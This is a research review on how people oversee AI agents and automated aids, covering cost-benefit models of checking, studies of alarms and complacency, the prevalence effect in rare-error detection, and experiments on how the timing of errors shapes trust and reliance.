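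*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 people who repeatedly choose whether to solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or verify it. Only verifying reveals how good the answer was. Accepting it unchecked gives people weaker evidence, which makes the AI look better than it is. Biswas measures overreliance as unchecked use, weighted by how wrong the answers were. When people learned from others' experiences, this measure stayed at about 0.30. When they also became more willing to accept answers unchecked because they saw their peers doing so, it rose to 0.51. Making other people's verification visible reversed the rise. Biswas presents the model as a way to isolate mechanisms, so the direction of these changes matters more than their size.

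### Why people underweight rare errors

People can also underrate errors that would be obvious if they happened, because those errors are rare. Users learn much of what they know about an agent from their own experience, and people who learn the odds from experience tend to act as if rare events were less likely than they are. People who read a description of the odds tend to do the opposite.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students choices between gambles. Half of them read the odds. The others sampled outcomes by clicking two buttons as often as they liked, then chose one to play for money. In one problem, the options were a certain loss of 3 points and a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32, which was slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared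 with 72% of those who sampled.

Small samples explain part of the difference. Students drew a median of 15 outcomes per problem, about seven from each button, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected took the gamble, but only 6 of the other 13 did. Students also gave more weight to recent draws. The second half of their samples predicted 75% of their choices, while the first half predicted only 59%.

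When users detect only a small share of an agent's errors, they see errors even less often than the agent makes them. A user who reviews 100 actions has an 82% chance of seeing no errors from agent B, compared with 3% for agent A.

*Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) describes an objection by Fox and Hadar, who attributed the underweighting of rare events entirely to sampling error. On that view, people respond sensibly to the odds they have seen, but small samples tend to contain too few rare events. An experiment in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (Barron and Yechiam, 2009) counts against this. In each of 100 rounds, 24 students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20, which have the same average loss. After each round they saw the results of both options, so everyone saw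 all 15 large losses. They still chose the risky option 74% of the time. Yet when asked for the probability of a large loss in the next round, they overestimated it, answering 27% on average when the observed rate was about 16%.

The same students chose the risky option 56% of the time right after a large loss and 77% of the time otherwise. Large losses were so rare that this drop barely changed the overall average. A tendency to go by recent outcomes can therefore explain both a sharp reaction to a failure and too little concern about rare failures the rest of the time. The running-average model also shows both patterns.

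It is less clear how quickly the reaction fades. In the second half of Barron and Yechiam's experiment, the drop after a loss was smaller and could have been due to chance. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) describes earlier research in which people's sensitivity to a rare event was lowest about three trials after the event and highest after 12 to 15 trials.

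Whether the reaction becomes permanent may depend on what people can still observe. The students in Barron and Yechiam's study kept seeing what the risky option would have paid, so they had reason to return to it. The buyer who goes back to doing invoices by hand, however, doesn't see which ones the agent would have got right.

Mittal and colleagues found that users of AI agents who had experienced a kind of failure rated it 0.6 points less severe on a five-point scale than users who had only read about it and thought it plausible. Those who had experienced the failure were also more willing to keep delegating. The researchers connect this to the difference between learning from experience and learning from description. However, the participants were all experienced users, most of whom delegated often, so the sample probably excluded people who had quit after a bad failure.

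### When checking pays

Checking takes time, so it can be sensible to leave some errors undetected. Let k be the cost of checking one action and L the loss from an error that gets through, and assume that catching an error avoids the loss. The expected cost of each action is:

without checking: e × L

with checking: k + e × (1 − d) × L

Checking is cheaper if e × d × L exceeds k, that is, if the error rate e exceeds k / (d × L). With L = 500, k = 5 and d = 0.5, the threshold is 2%.

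| Error rate | Does the user check? | Undetected error rate | User's cost per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Yes | 1.25% | 11.25 |
| 2.1% | Yes | 1.05% | 10.25 |
| 1.9% | No | 1.90% | 9.50 |
| 1.25% | No | 1.25% | 6.25 |
| 0.5% | No | 0.50% | 2.50 |

When the agent's error rate falls from 2.5% to 1.9%, the user stops checking, and the undetected error rate rises from 1.25% to 1.9%. The user is still better off, because the time saved outweighs the harm from the extra errors. The undetected error rate drops below its starting level only when the agent's error rate falls below 1.25%, half its original level.

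With the same L and k, the user would check agent A but not agent B. With A, the user would lose 7 per action, including 5 from checking, and 40 errors would get through in 10,000 actions. With B, the user would lose only 5 per action, but all 100 of its errors would get through.

The benefit of checking depends on e × d, the rate of errors the user sees while checking everything. In the worked example, the user should keep checking as long as they catch an error in at least 1% of actions. Once they stop, they no longer see these errors, so they may not find out if an update makes the agent worse. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often people should confirm the steps of an agent's task, makes the similar point that as errors become rarer, occasional checks do less to catch mistakes and more to keep the user's trust accurate.

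*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports that some people verify a result only when it looks suspicious. This saves effort, but results that look right go unchecked even when an error in them would cause a large loss.

### Partial checking and mistaken beliefs

Undetected errors jump in the worked example because the user checks either fully or not at all. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a user who can choose how long to check. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is:

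1 − exp(−V/κ)

Here κ is the average time it takes to find an error. If repairing a detected error costs R minutes, the threshold error rate and the best checking time above it are:

e† = κ / (L − R)

V = κ ln(e / e†)

With κ = 5, R = 10 and L = 600 minutes, the threshold is 0.85%. The user should spend about 12 minutes checking a draft from an AI model with a 10% error rate, and less than one minute if the error rate is 1%. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an undetected error. A better model saves time but does not reduce undetected errors until its error rate falls below 0.85%. Checking time falls gradually to zero at that point. If the user instead stops checking at the first error found, the share of drafts that go out with an undetected error rises slightly as the model improves, from 0.60% at an error rate of 30% to 0.84% at 2%.

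Lijo also tested an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, on short financial briefs, each containing nine figures that it could look up in company filings. Its prompt gave the cost of a lookup, the cost of a missed error and the error rate of the AI that had drafted the briefs. In 96% of reviews, it looked up either none of the figures or all nine. It switched from none to all nine between stated error rates of 2% and 5%, close to the 4.5% at which a full check becomes worthwhile. A single lookup caught about a third of the errors, so partial checks had some value. The test covered one AI model responding to costs stated in its prompt, and it doesn't show whether people also check all or nothing.

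Users who are wrong about the error rate can lose time and miss errors. In Lijo's model, a user who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are spends less time checking but loses 33.5 minutes per task overall, provided the true error rate is above 8.5%. A user who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses about 7 minutes. In the experiment, reviewers who were told that the error rate was 3% when it was 30% left a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, while those who were told the true rate left none.

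Users therefore need a good deal of evidence before they stop checking. According to Lijo, a user needs 352 error-free drafts to establish with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85%. For the 2% threshold in the worked example, the same method gives 149. Both figures assume that the user catches every error. If the user catches only half, the number of clean checks needed for the 2% threshold rises to 299.

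### When others bear the loss

If the user knows the error rate and bears the whole loss, deciding not to check harms nobody else, even if more errors get through. The decision harms other people when they bear part of the loss. If the user bears only 100 of the 500 that an undetected error costs, the threshold for checking rises from 2% to 10%. With an error rate of 5%, skipping the check costs the user 5 per action and checking costs 7.50, so the user doesn't check. For everyone combined, skipping the check costs 25 and checking costs 17.50. The bookkeeper is in a similar position if he spends his own time on checks while his company loses the money from a bad payment.

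*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses this conflict between a worker and an employer. The worker chooses whether to do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI, and how carefully to check the result. Small changes in ability can make even a worker who judges the AI correctly switch abruptly between manual work, unchecked delegation and checked delegation. Workers who are good at checking can become more valuable to the employer, while those who are poor at it may delegate even when this leaves the employer worse off.

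A more capable AI can make the second problem worse. In Huang and colleagues' main example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. If the AI improves but remains less reliable than the worker, more workers accept its output unchecked, because they save effort and bear only part of the loss from its errors. A worker who becomes slightly better at checking can also produce worse output, if the improvement leads them to delegate before they can catch enough errors.

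Huang and colleagues showed how real data could fit the model using one clinician's diagnoses of 38 chest X-ray cases. A diagnosis counted as successful only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician succeeded in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with the AI. The AI alone succeeded in 36.8%. The clinician took about a third less time per case with the AI. Under the model, these figures imply that the clinician detected only 9.3% of the AI's errors, but this estimate is very uncertain because there were so few cases.

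## Laboratory studies of alarms and automated aids

The share of a system's errors that people catch depends on what kinds of errors it makes and how often. Researchers have studied this for decades with alarms and automated monitoring aids. In many experiments, people do one task by hand while watching another that a computer partly handles, so attending to one leaves less attention for the other.

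### False alarms and misses

The operator of an alarm system is supposed to act when the alarm sounds and leave the equipment alone when it doesn't. The researcher Joachim Meyer called the first response compliance and the second reliance, a narrower meaning of "reliance" than the usual one. In principle, each should depend on a different error, because false alarms give people a reason to doubt alerts, while misses give them a reason to doubt that all is well when the alarm is silent. If an alarm often sounds for nothing but never misses a fault, its operator should check every alert and ignore the equipment the rest of the time.

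Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether people behave this way in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. On half of the 30-second trials, the gauge went out of its safe range and the student had to press a key. Some students had no aid, and some had a perfect aid that spoke an alert. The others had an aid that was right on 60% of trials and made only one type of error, and the researchers told them which type. After 20 practice trials, each student did 80 more.

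| Aid | Alerts in 80 trials | False alarms | Misses | Sensitivity (d′) | Response time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 |
| Prone to false alarms | 72 | 32 | 0 | 2.04 | 1.91 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 2.61 | 0.88 |

Sensitivity measures how well people distinguished real failures from normal readings, regardless of how readily they pressed the key overall. Students whose aid gave false alarms did worse on both measures than students with no aid. Those whose aid missed failures did about as well as the unaided group, and they caught 95% of the failures the aid missed.

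Misses did not weaken compliance. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alerts as fast as those with the perfect aid. False alarms seemed to weaken both responses. Students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a genuine alert as those with the perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also steered worse than the perfect-aid group on trials with no alert, although silence from their aid always meant that nothing was wrong.

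Dixon and colleagues offer three possible reasons for this spillover. Frequent alerts may disrupt other work. False alarms are easier to notice than misses, so they may lower people's opinion of the aid as a whole. Or people may look at the gauge in advance to be ready for the next alert. This last explanation is quite plausible because the aid sounded on 90% of trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds in. A student could look at the gauge early to prepare for an alert that would almost certainly come, without distrusting the aid's silence.

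An eye-tracking experiment with simulated drone flights came closer to Meyer's original distinction. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) also compared two aids that were 60% reliable. The aid prone to misses drew people's eyes away from their surveillance task, while the one prone to false alarms made them slower to look at the instruments after an alert.

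False alarms are often a larger share of alerts in practice than in these experiments. In Dixon and colleagues' false-alarm condition, 56% of alerts were genuine because half of all trials contained a failure. But if 1 in 1,000 invoices is fraudulent, and an agent flags every fraudulent invoice and 1% of the legitimate ones, only about 9% of its warnings will be genuine. Users can therefore have good reason to dismiss warnings even from an agent that is very good at detecting fraud.

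### The 70% estimate

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon estimated how reliable an aid must be to be better than no aid. They scored 35 comparisons from 16 studies by whether the aid had significantly helped, significantly hurt or made no clear difference. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed from harm to benefit at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%. The 70% figure became a rule of thumb. Yang and colleagues, for example, cited it as their reason for not testing less reliable aids.

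A later meta-analysis, *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), found much more uncertainty. The researchers wanted a minimum standard for software that warns air traffic controllers of potential conflicts between aircraft. They kept nine of the earlier analysis's 16 studies, dropping most of the rest for lack of a suitable comparison with unaided work, and added three others. They also measured the size of each effect, not just whether it was statistically significant. They estimated that aided and unaided performance were equal at 65% reliability, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%.

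Reliability explained only 24% of the variation in how much the aids helped. In one visual search task, an aid that was 67% reliable greatly improved performance, while in a drone-flying task an aid that was 64% reliable made it worse. Only two of the 12 studies, one of them Dixon and colleagues' experiment, found any harm from an aid, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Rein and colleagues point out that without these two studies, the data would contain no crossover from benefit to harm to estimate.

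The same analysis weakens the general claim that false alarms are worse than misses. Aids with more false alarms seemed to help less, but the trend reversed when Rein and colleagues removed four extreme results. How much an aid helped had no clear relationship with the share of its alerts that were genuine. In another visual search experiment, only 23% of an aid's alerts were genuine, yet people did much better with it than without. Searching was their only task, so false alarms could not interrupt other work.

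The reliability figure also depends on what researchers count. The aircraft software exceeded 65% if Rein and colleagues gave it credit for every pair of aircraft it had correctly left alone, and fell below that if they gave it none. Similarly, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, but finishes only 61% of its 50-step tasks without an error, is far above the threshold if they count steps and below it if they count tasks.

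Even a precise threshold would be of little help in deciding when to use an agent. In these studies, people had all the raw information and remained responsible for the task, so the aid could only improve or worsen work they were doing anyway. An agent does the work for them. An agent that is right 60% of the time may save a lot of effort if its mistakes are easy to spot and fix, but 95% may be far too low if a mistake can empty a bank account.

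### Complacency

Aviation researchers use "complacency" to mean failing to monitor a system because one assumes, without good reason, that it is working. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) suspected that complacency depends on a system's consistency as well as its reliability.

They tested this with 24 adults who did three simulated cockpit tasks at once. Participants kept a target centred and managed fuel by hand, while a computer watched four meters and corrected any malfunctions it detected. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. When the computer missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted before the fault corrected itself. These failures were silent defects because the display still looked normal to anyone who checked only the light.

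The computer detected 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for some participants and 9 in every block for others. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9. People with the alternating computer noticed more of its failures from the second block onwards, and their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth. The rate stayed low among people whose computer was consistent. For the final 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the computer's monitoring. The people who had used a consistent computer then improved, but still caught fewer malfunctions than the others.

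Parasuraman and colleagues attribute this to what the psychologist Ellen Langer called premature cognitive commitment, a fixed attitude that people form when they first encounter something and that repetition reinforces. On this account, people who use a consistent computer decide early how closely to watch it and don't reconsider.

People whose computer consistently missed seven malfunctions per block caught no larger a share of those malfunctions than people whose computer consistently missed two. This suggests that frequent failures don't keep people alert if the failures are easy to overlook. But the groups were small, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. If both groups did catch the same share, fewer malfunctions went undetected with the more reliable computer, because it missed fewer to begin with.

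The researchers had told participants that the computer was imperfect and asked them to catch its failures, but had also told them to focus on the two manual tasks, which may have mattered more. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh report in their fuller 1993 account that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the automation was consistent. So people could recognise the failures, but they weren't looking for them when they had other work to do. This is a serious problem for the oversight of agents, since people usually delegate work so that they can do something else.

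### The first failure after a long good run

A long run without failures makes the first one easy to miss, partly because people look less often. Each uneventful check gives them less reason to make the next. If a fault is visible for ten seconds, someone who glances at the display every five seconds will look while it is there, but someone who glances once a minute has about a one in six chance of doing so.

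The other reason is that an odd result is less likely to be wrong when it comes from an agent with a good record. Suppose 80% of an agent's wrong invoices look odd in some way, but so do 5% of its correct ones. If the agent gets one invoice in ten wrong, an odd-looking invoice has a 64% chance of being wrong. If it gets one in 200 wrong, the chance is only 7%. A bookkeeper with a very reliable agent is therefore usually right to assume that an odd entry has an innocent explanation, but the same assumption will lead him to approve the first real error even if he looks straight at it.

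Parasuraman and colleagues expected complacency to cause problems even with automation that is 99% to 100% reliable, although they tested nothing above 87.5%. The effect of a first failure depends heavily on whether people notice it. A failure they notice works against complacency, because it lowers trust much more than a single success raises it.

### The prevalence effect

People whose only task is to search also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and other psychologists documented this tendency, called the prevalence effect, in visual searches like those that radiologists and airport baggage screeners do.

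Part of the effect is a sensible response to the odds. Signal detection theory, the standard theory of such decisions, gives a rule for when to report a target. Let the strength of the evidence be how many times likelier it is that a person would see what they see if a target were present than if it were absent. To keep the expected cost lowest, they should report a target when:

strength of evidence > [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

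Here p is the share of items that contain a target. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 1 when half the items are targets and 9 when a tenth are. Someone who follows the rule will then miss a larger share of targets when they are rare, but will still make the fewest errors overall. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for one target in ten returns to 1. The prevalence effect does the most harm when people consider how rare targets are but neglect how harmful a miss would be, as they might with a rare agent action that could delete a database.

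In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. In one, the students knew what proportion of the cells was cancerous but got no feedback after practice. They missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells when the proportion was 10%, and wrongly reported cancer in more than half of the healthy cells when it was 90%.

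#### Pooling several judgements

One possible remedy is to take a majority vote among several people. At moderate prevalence, majority votes of seven students contained fewer errors than a typical student's answers. At 10% prevalence, however, larger groups missed more cancerous cells than smaller ones.

The reason is simple arithmetic. If each person has a probability c of being right about an image, and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability:

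c³ + 3c²(1 − c)

When people miss targets independently, the miss rate of a majority vote is higher than each person's if each misses more than half of the targets, and lower if each misses less than half. For example, if each of seven people misses 30% of targets, the majority misses about 13%. If each misses 60%, the majority misses 71%. When reviewers tend to miss the same targets, the majority's miss rate stays closer to that of a single person.

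A different voting rule, which flags an item after a single report, can reduce misses. Under this rule, three independent reviewers who each miss 60% of targets will together miss only 22%. There will also be more false alarms, since any one reviewer can raise one.

Epping and colleagues looked for a better method in a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Of the images that needed labels, 20% showed cancerous cells. The platform mixed in other images with known answers and gave users feedback on those. The researchers varied whether 20% or 50% of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, and whether users gave a yes-or-no answer or a probability.

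When 20% of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. Pooling nine yes-or-no answers reduced the miss rate only to 28%. Pooling probability estimates worked better, because a person who would have answered "no" could still express some suspicion.

The largest improvement came from correcting the pooled probabilities for the group's bias. The correction turns a probability p into a new one, f(p):

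ln[f(p) / (1 − f(p))] = α ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

The parameter β raises or lowers all the probabilities, and α makes them more or less extreme. The researchers estimated both from the images with known answers. Before the correction, about 75% of the images that the group gave a 29% to 43% probability of cancer were cancerous, but those cancers counted as misses because their probabilities were below 50%. With α at 1, a β of about 1.7 would turn a pooled probability of 36% into 75%.

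When Epping and colleagues corrected each person's answers separately, individuals missed about 60% of the cancerous cells, and pooling the corrected answers barely helped. When they also corrected the pooled result, misses fell to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. Pooling had reduced the random differences between people but not their shared underestimate, and correcting the group's result could remove it.

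Changing the feedback also worked. People who saw equal numbers of cancerous and healthy cells in the feedback images missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images, but they raised more false alarms. Airports use a similar idea when they insert fictional threats into X-ray images of bags. Both the correction and the feedback require cases with known answers, which are easier to collect for blood cells than for an agent's work.

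The prevalence effect reduces the benefit of making an agent more accurate, but it can reverse that benefit only for reviewers who missed very few errors to begin with. When errors become ten times rarer, the number that get through can rise only if people were missing less than a tenth of them before. For example, at 10% prevalence, missing 51% of targets leaves about 5 undetected in every 100 items. At 1% prevalence, even missing every target would leave only 1 in 100 undetected.

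### Applying the findings to agents

An agent that asks permission before some actions works much like an alarm, with each request serving as an alert and each action taken without asking as silence. Most requests concern harmless actions and are in effect false alarms, so approval fatigue is a form of low compliance. The students in Dixon and colleagues' study responded to false alarms by checking more slowly and carefully, but they had one gauge to check and a bonus for doing well. A user with dozens of requests to review and other work to finish has more reason to stop reading the requests.

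Another difference is that Dixon and colleagues' students saw a green or red screen after every trial showing whether they had been right, so they learned about misses almost as quickly as about false alarms. Users of agents rarely learn about misses that quickly, so they will tend to judge an agent more by its false alarms than the students did. A developer who responds to complaints by making an agent ask for approval less often could please users while increasing the number of harmful actions that nobody reviews.

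The tasks in these experiments were also short and well defined. Participants knew what a failure looked like, and the evidence was on the screen. Someone reviewing an agent's code, however, may have to find an unfamiliar kind of error in hundreds of lines. The size of the laboratory effects is therefore a poor guide to how many errors reviewers of agents will miss. The reasons for missing them are still present in work with agents, though: divided attention, rare errors and a good track record.

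Parasuraman and colleagues' result on consistency is harder to apply to agents. Agents are often good at some tasks and poor at others, but this variation may not keep users alert as the alternating computer did. Participants in that experiment could see a malfunction on the meters if they looked. If an agent's performance varies mainly in how many silent defects it leaves, its record will look consistent to users.

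## Experiments on early, late and gradual errors

Most of the alarm experiments varied how often a system erred. A smaller group of experiments held the number of errors fixed and varied their timing. Early errors did more damage in some of these experiments, and late errors did more in others. Much of this conflict comes from what the researchers measured. Early errors tend to look worse in studies of what people did during the session, and late errors in studies of how people rated the system afterward.

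### Early errors and reliance

Kim, Yang and Zhang (2023), in *When Algorithms Err*, ran two experiments in which a predictive algorithm made a substantial error either when people had just started using it or after extended use. An early error substantially reduced reliance, which stayed low, while a late error reduced it less and only temporarily. When users had more control over how to use the predictions, the timing of the error no longer had a significant effect. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, which despite its title describes Kim's work on error timing, adds that people who could adjust how much they depended on the AI were more satisfied and more willing to rely on it.

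Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, also found that early errors reduced reliance more, but only temporarily. Their 208 participants evaluated each of 14 legal cases before and after seeing an algorithm's advice. Reported trust fell after both early and late errors and quickly recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered. This result is weaker support for a timing effect than it looks, because a significant fall in one group and not in the other doesn't prove that the two groups differed.

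Kahr and colleagues suggest that people build trust while a system performs well, which makes them more tolerant of an occasional error. This fits an earlier experiment from the same group, *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid*, in which participants estimated jail terms in 20 criminal cases and their reported trust in an accurate model rose over the session. The Beta model also gives less weight to an error that follows a longer record.

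### Late errors and final ratings

Freel and colleagues, by contrast, found only a small difference in trust between early and late errors. Their 364 participants played a military operator or a social media moderator while a classifier labelled 14 images, then rated their trust in it once on a five-point scale. Trust averaged 3.01 when the single error came last and 3.11 when it came first. The severity of a late error made a larger difference, with trust averaging 2.72 after a severe error and 3.35 after a mild one.

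Individual groups differed significantly only in the military setting, where a severe final error left trust about 0.85 points below that of people who saw no errors. The corresponding gap in the social media setting was 0.55 points, which could be due to chance. With 16 groups of about 23 people each, the experiment could easily have missed real effects. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no errors, the evidence that timing and severity interact weakened (p = 0.08).

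A more basic problem with the design is that people who saw the error first then saw 13 correct classifications before rating the system, while those who saw it last saw none. One participant who saw the error first said that the classifier "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". The low ratings from people who saw the error last may therefore reflect how recent it was, and they don't show that its effect would have lasted.

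*Examining Trust Erosion in Human-AI Collaboration* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Luebbers and colleagues in which 53 people watched videos of a robot whose failures came early, midway or late. They rated its competence after each video and again from memory at the end. The average of the ratings after each video was about the same in all three groups, but the final ratings of competence and trust were significantly lower in the group that saw the failures last.

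Mesters, in *When the AI is wrong*, found a similar split between ratings and behaviour. In a simulated chemical plant, 197 people estimated how much of an image was orange, which stood for the amount of a reactive substance in a container. They then saw an AI's recommendation and gave a final estimate. The AI was wrong on 10% of trials. Mesters measured reliance by the weight people gave to the advice, which is usually calculated as:

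weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 40%, hears 60% from the AI and settles on 50% gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Mesters had expected early errors to reduce both trust and reliance more than late ones. Instead, people rated the AI as less trustworthy after a late error than after an early one, and the weight they gave its advice did not differ significantly between the groups. Mesters suggests that many participants may not have noticed the errors. That could explain why the weights didn't differ, but enough people must have noticed the errors to affect the ratings.

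Other robot studies have had mixed results on whether early errors do more harm than later ones. According to the same 2024 paper by Freel and colleagues, Desai and colleagues found that errors at the start of an interaction harmed trust less than errors in the middle or at the end. Rossi and colleagues found that severe errors did more harm at the start.

| Experiment | Measure | Which error did more damage? |
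|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Reliance | Early; no significant difference when users had more control |
| Kahr and colleagues | Reliance | Early, but reliance recovered |
| Kahr and colleagues | Reported trust | Trust fell after both and recovered |
| Mesters | Weight on advice | No significant difference |
| Mesters | Rated trustworthiness | Late |
| Luebbers and colleagues | Ratings after each video | No clear difference |
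| Luebbers and colleagues | Final ratings | Late |
| Freel and colleagues | Final rating | Late, if severe and in the military setting |
| Rossi and colleagues | Trust | Early, if severe |

### Streaks of success and failure

Errors can also come in runs. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, tested whether the order of successes and failures matters to people who see the whole record at once. They recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of 810, after excluding the fastest and slowest. Each participant saw 24 records of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure, and decided for each record whether to count on the next outcome being a success. Some participants learned that the records were an AI's stock predictions, some that they were a person's, and some that they came from rolls of dice. The records were the same in every group.

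Herold and colleagues measured the effect of the success rate by comparing each record that had five or six successes with the same record with the successes and failures swapped. People counted on the AI 56 percentage points more often when its record was mostly successful. The difference was 61 points for human forecasters and 30 for dice.

Reversing a record of outcomes so that its successes came later had almost no effect on people's willingness to count on the AI or the human forecaster. For example, one record had failures in fifth and seventh place, and its reverse had them in second and fourth. With dice, the same change made people 14 points less willing to count on another success. This is a form of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that chance outcomes will even out.

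So people don't seem to have a general rule of giving more weight to an AI's early errors or to its latest ones. When they can see the record, they mostly count the errors. But participants in this experiment had no reason to remember earlier outcomes, and the failures they saw had no consequences for them. Order may matter more to someone who experiences the errors one at a time. *Interacting with fallible AI*, the image study described next, cites a 2024 experiment by Wang and colleagues in which consecutive errors damaged trust more than the same number of scattered ones.

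Herold and colleagues also told participants how well their own guesses had done, and let them choose an AI or a human forecaster for a final round. Among people who had been judging AI records, 65% chose the AI after good results and 47% after bad ones. Among those who had been judging human forecasters, 25% chose a human after good results and 12% after bad ones. The two drops did not differ significantly, so they are not evidence that people are more likely to leave an AI than a person after bad results.

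### Gradual decline

A system can also get worse gradually. *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) reports four experiments in which a total of 131 people classified 216 images, first alone and later with advice that supposedly came from an AI. Depending on the experiment, they sorted geometric shapes into two types or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first three blocks of 24 images. Its accuracy fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in the next three blocks, then returned to 90% for the last three.

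Participants rated their trust and distrust five times. Ratings didn't change noticeably after the first drop, to 75%. Trust was lower and distrust higher than before only after the block at 45%. (The paper's abstract reports that trust rose and distrust fell, but its results and conclusion show the opposite.) The first drop was easy to miss because it raised the expected number of errors in a block from 2.4 to 6, so someone who recognised half of them would have gone from noticing about one to noticing three.

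When the advice improved again, trust and distrust did not return to their earlier levels, but people's use of the advice apparently did. Their sensitivity, the d′ measure from the alarm experiments, was 2.0 before the decline, 1.3 to 1.4 during it and 2.0 afterwards. Their self-reported use of the advice also returned to its starting level. People can therefore trust a system less and still use it as much as before. That served them well here because the advice had become good again, but it would have been misuse if the decline had been permanent.

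People followed the AI's advice even when it was wrong, which lowered their sensitivity on those images by about 0.65 compared with when they had classified the same images alone.

The experiments also tested whether a warning would protect people. Half of the participants first read that the AI's errors might be obvious to humans, that their intuition was a useful guide to less obvious ones, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The others read that the AI generally performed well, despite some errors, and that they should use it.

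The warning didn't help overall. Sensitivity improved by 0.85 over working alone among people who read the warning and by 0.89 among those who didn't, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The warned group gained slightly less from correct advice, and any protection against wrong advice was too small to distinguish from zero. Results also varied across the four experiments, as the warning seemed to help in the laboratory version of the shapes task and to hurt in the online version. This is good evidence that a single warning at the start does little, but poor evidence that scepticism makes people perform worse. The paper mentions another experiment, by Bo and colleagues, in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen throughout did reduce over-reliance.

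### Explaining the conflict

The choice of measure explains more of the disagreement than any other factor. Luebbers and colleagues and Mesters each found that late errors lowered a rating while another measure in the same experiment showed no difference, so differences between tasks or participants cannot be the reason. Kahr and colleagues tracked reported trust through the session and saw it fall and recover in both groups, so the explanation is not simply that trust responds to late errors and reliance to early ones. How much an error lowers a rating depends on how many good results people see in between. A running average that gives recent outcomes the most weight predicts this pattern. Rossi and colleagues' result is the main exception.

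This doesn't explain why early errors reduced reliance more, or why the reduction lasted in one experiment and not in another. People's control over how they use the system may be part of the answer. If they have to either accept a prediction or ignore it, someone who loses trust early may ignore the system for good, which leaves little chance for their trust to recover. If they can give a prediction partial weight, they can rely on it less and still compare it with their own judgement. Participants in Mesters's experiment and in Kahr and colleagues' saw the advice on every case and could then revise their first answer. The timing of errors made no significant difference to reliance in Mesters's experiment. In Kahr and colleagues', reliance fell after an early error but later recovered, so control may shorten the effect without preventing it.

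If people are free to abandon the system altogether, the hot stove effect could make early errors more harmful than they appear in experiments where people see every recommendation.

An error's severity affects how much damage it does but does not explain whether early or late errors are worse. In the two experiments in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022), people's aversion to an AI forecaster relative to a human one disappeared as the AI's error became smaller or the human's became larger. This may be why Kim and colleagues, who used a substantial error, found such a large effect. But Freel and colleagues found that severe errors were worse at the end, while Rossi and colleagues found that they were worse at the start.

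Severe errors seem harder to recover from. In Freel and colleagues' military setting, some participants who first saw a severe error remained wary even after 13 correct classifications. One said that the later successes didn't "mean anything" because the system could still make substantial mistakes. Freel and colleagues' 2024 paper also describes an experiment by Correia and colleagues, in which 97 people worked on a puzzle with a social robot that malfunctioned. When the robot explained the failure, people lost less trust, but only if the consequences were mild.

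Finally, the sessions were short. Freel and colleagues' survey took about 14 minutes, so a "late" error in it would be a very early one for somebody who uses an agent every day. Kahr's dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), includes a delivery-planning experiment with four sessions over two weeks, and interviews with logistics professionals who had used an AI planning tool for several years. Kahr concludes that some first experiences can anchor people's behaviour and lead to temporary overreliance or underreliance, and that people grow more tolerant of errors as they become familiar with a system, though this tolerance is not always appropriate.

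### Which timing claims survive

These experiments support the claim that late errors do the most damage only when damage is measured by ratings that people give soon afterwards. None of them shows that a late error reduces reliance more than an early one. A company that surveys users the day after a failure will probably underestimate how much they will rely on the agent later.

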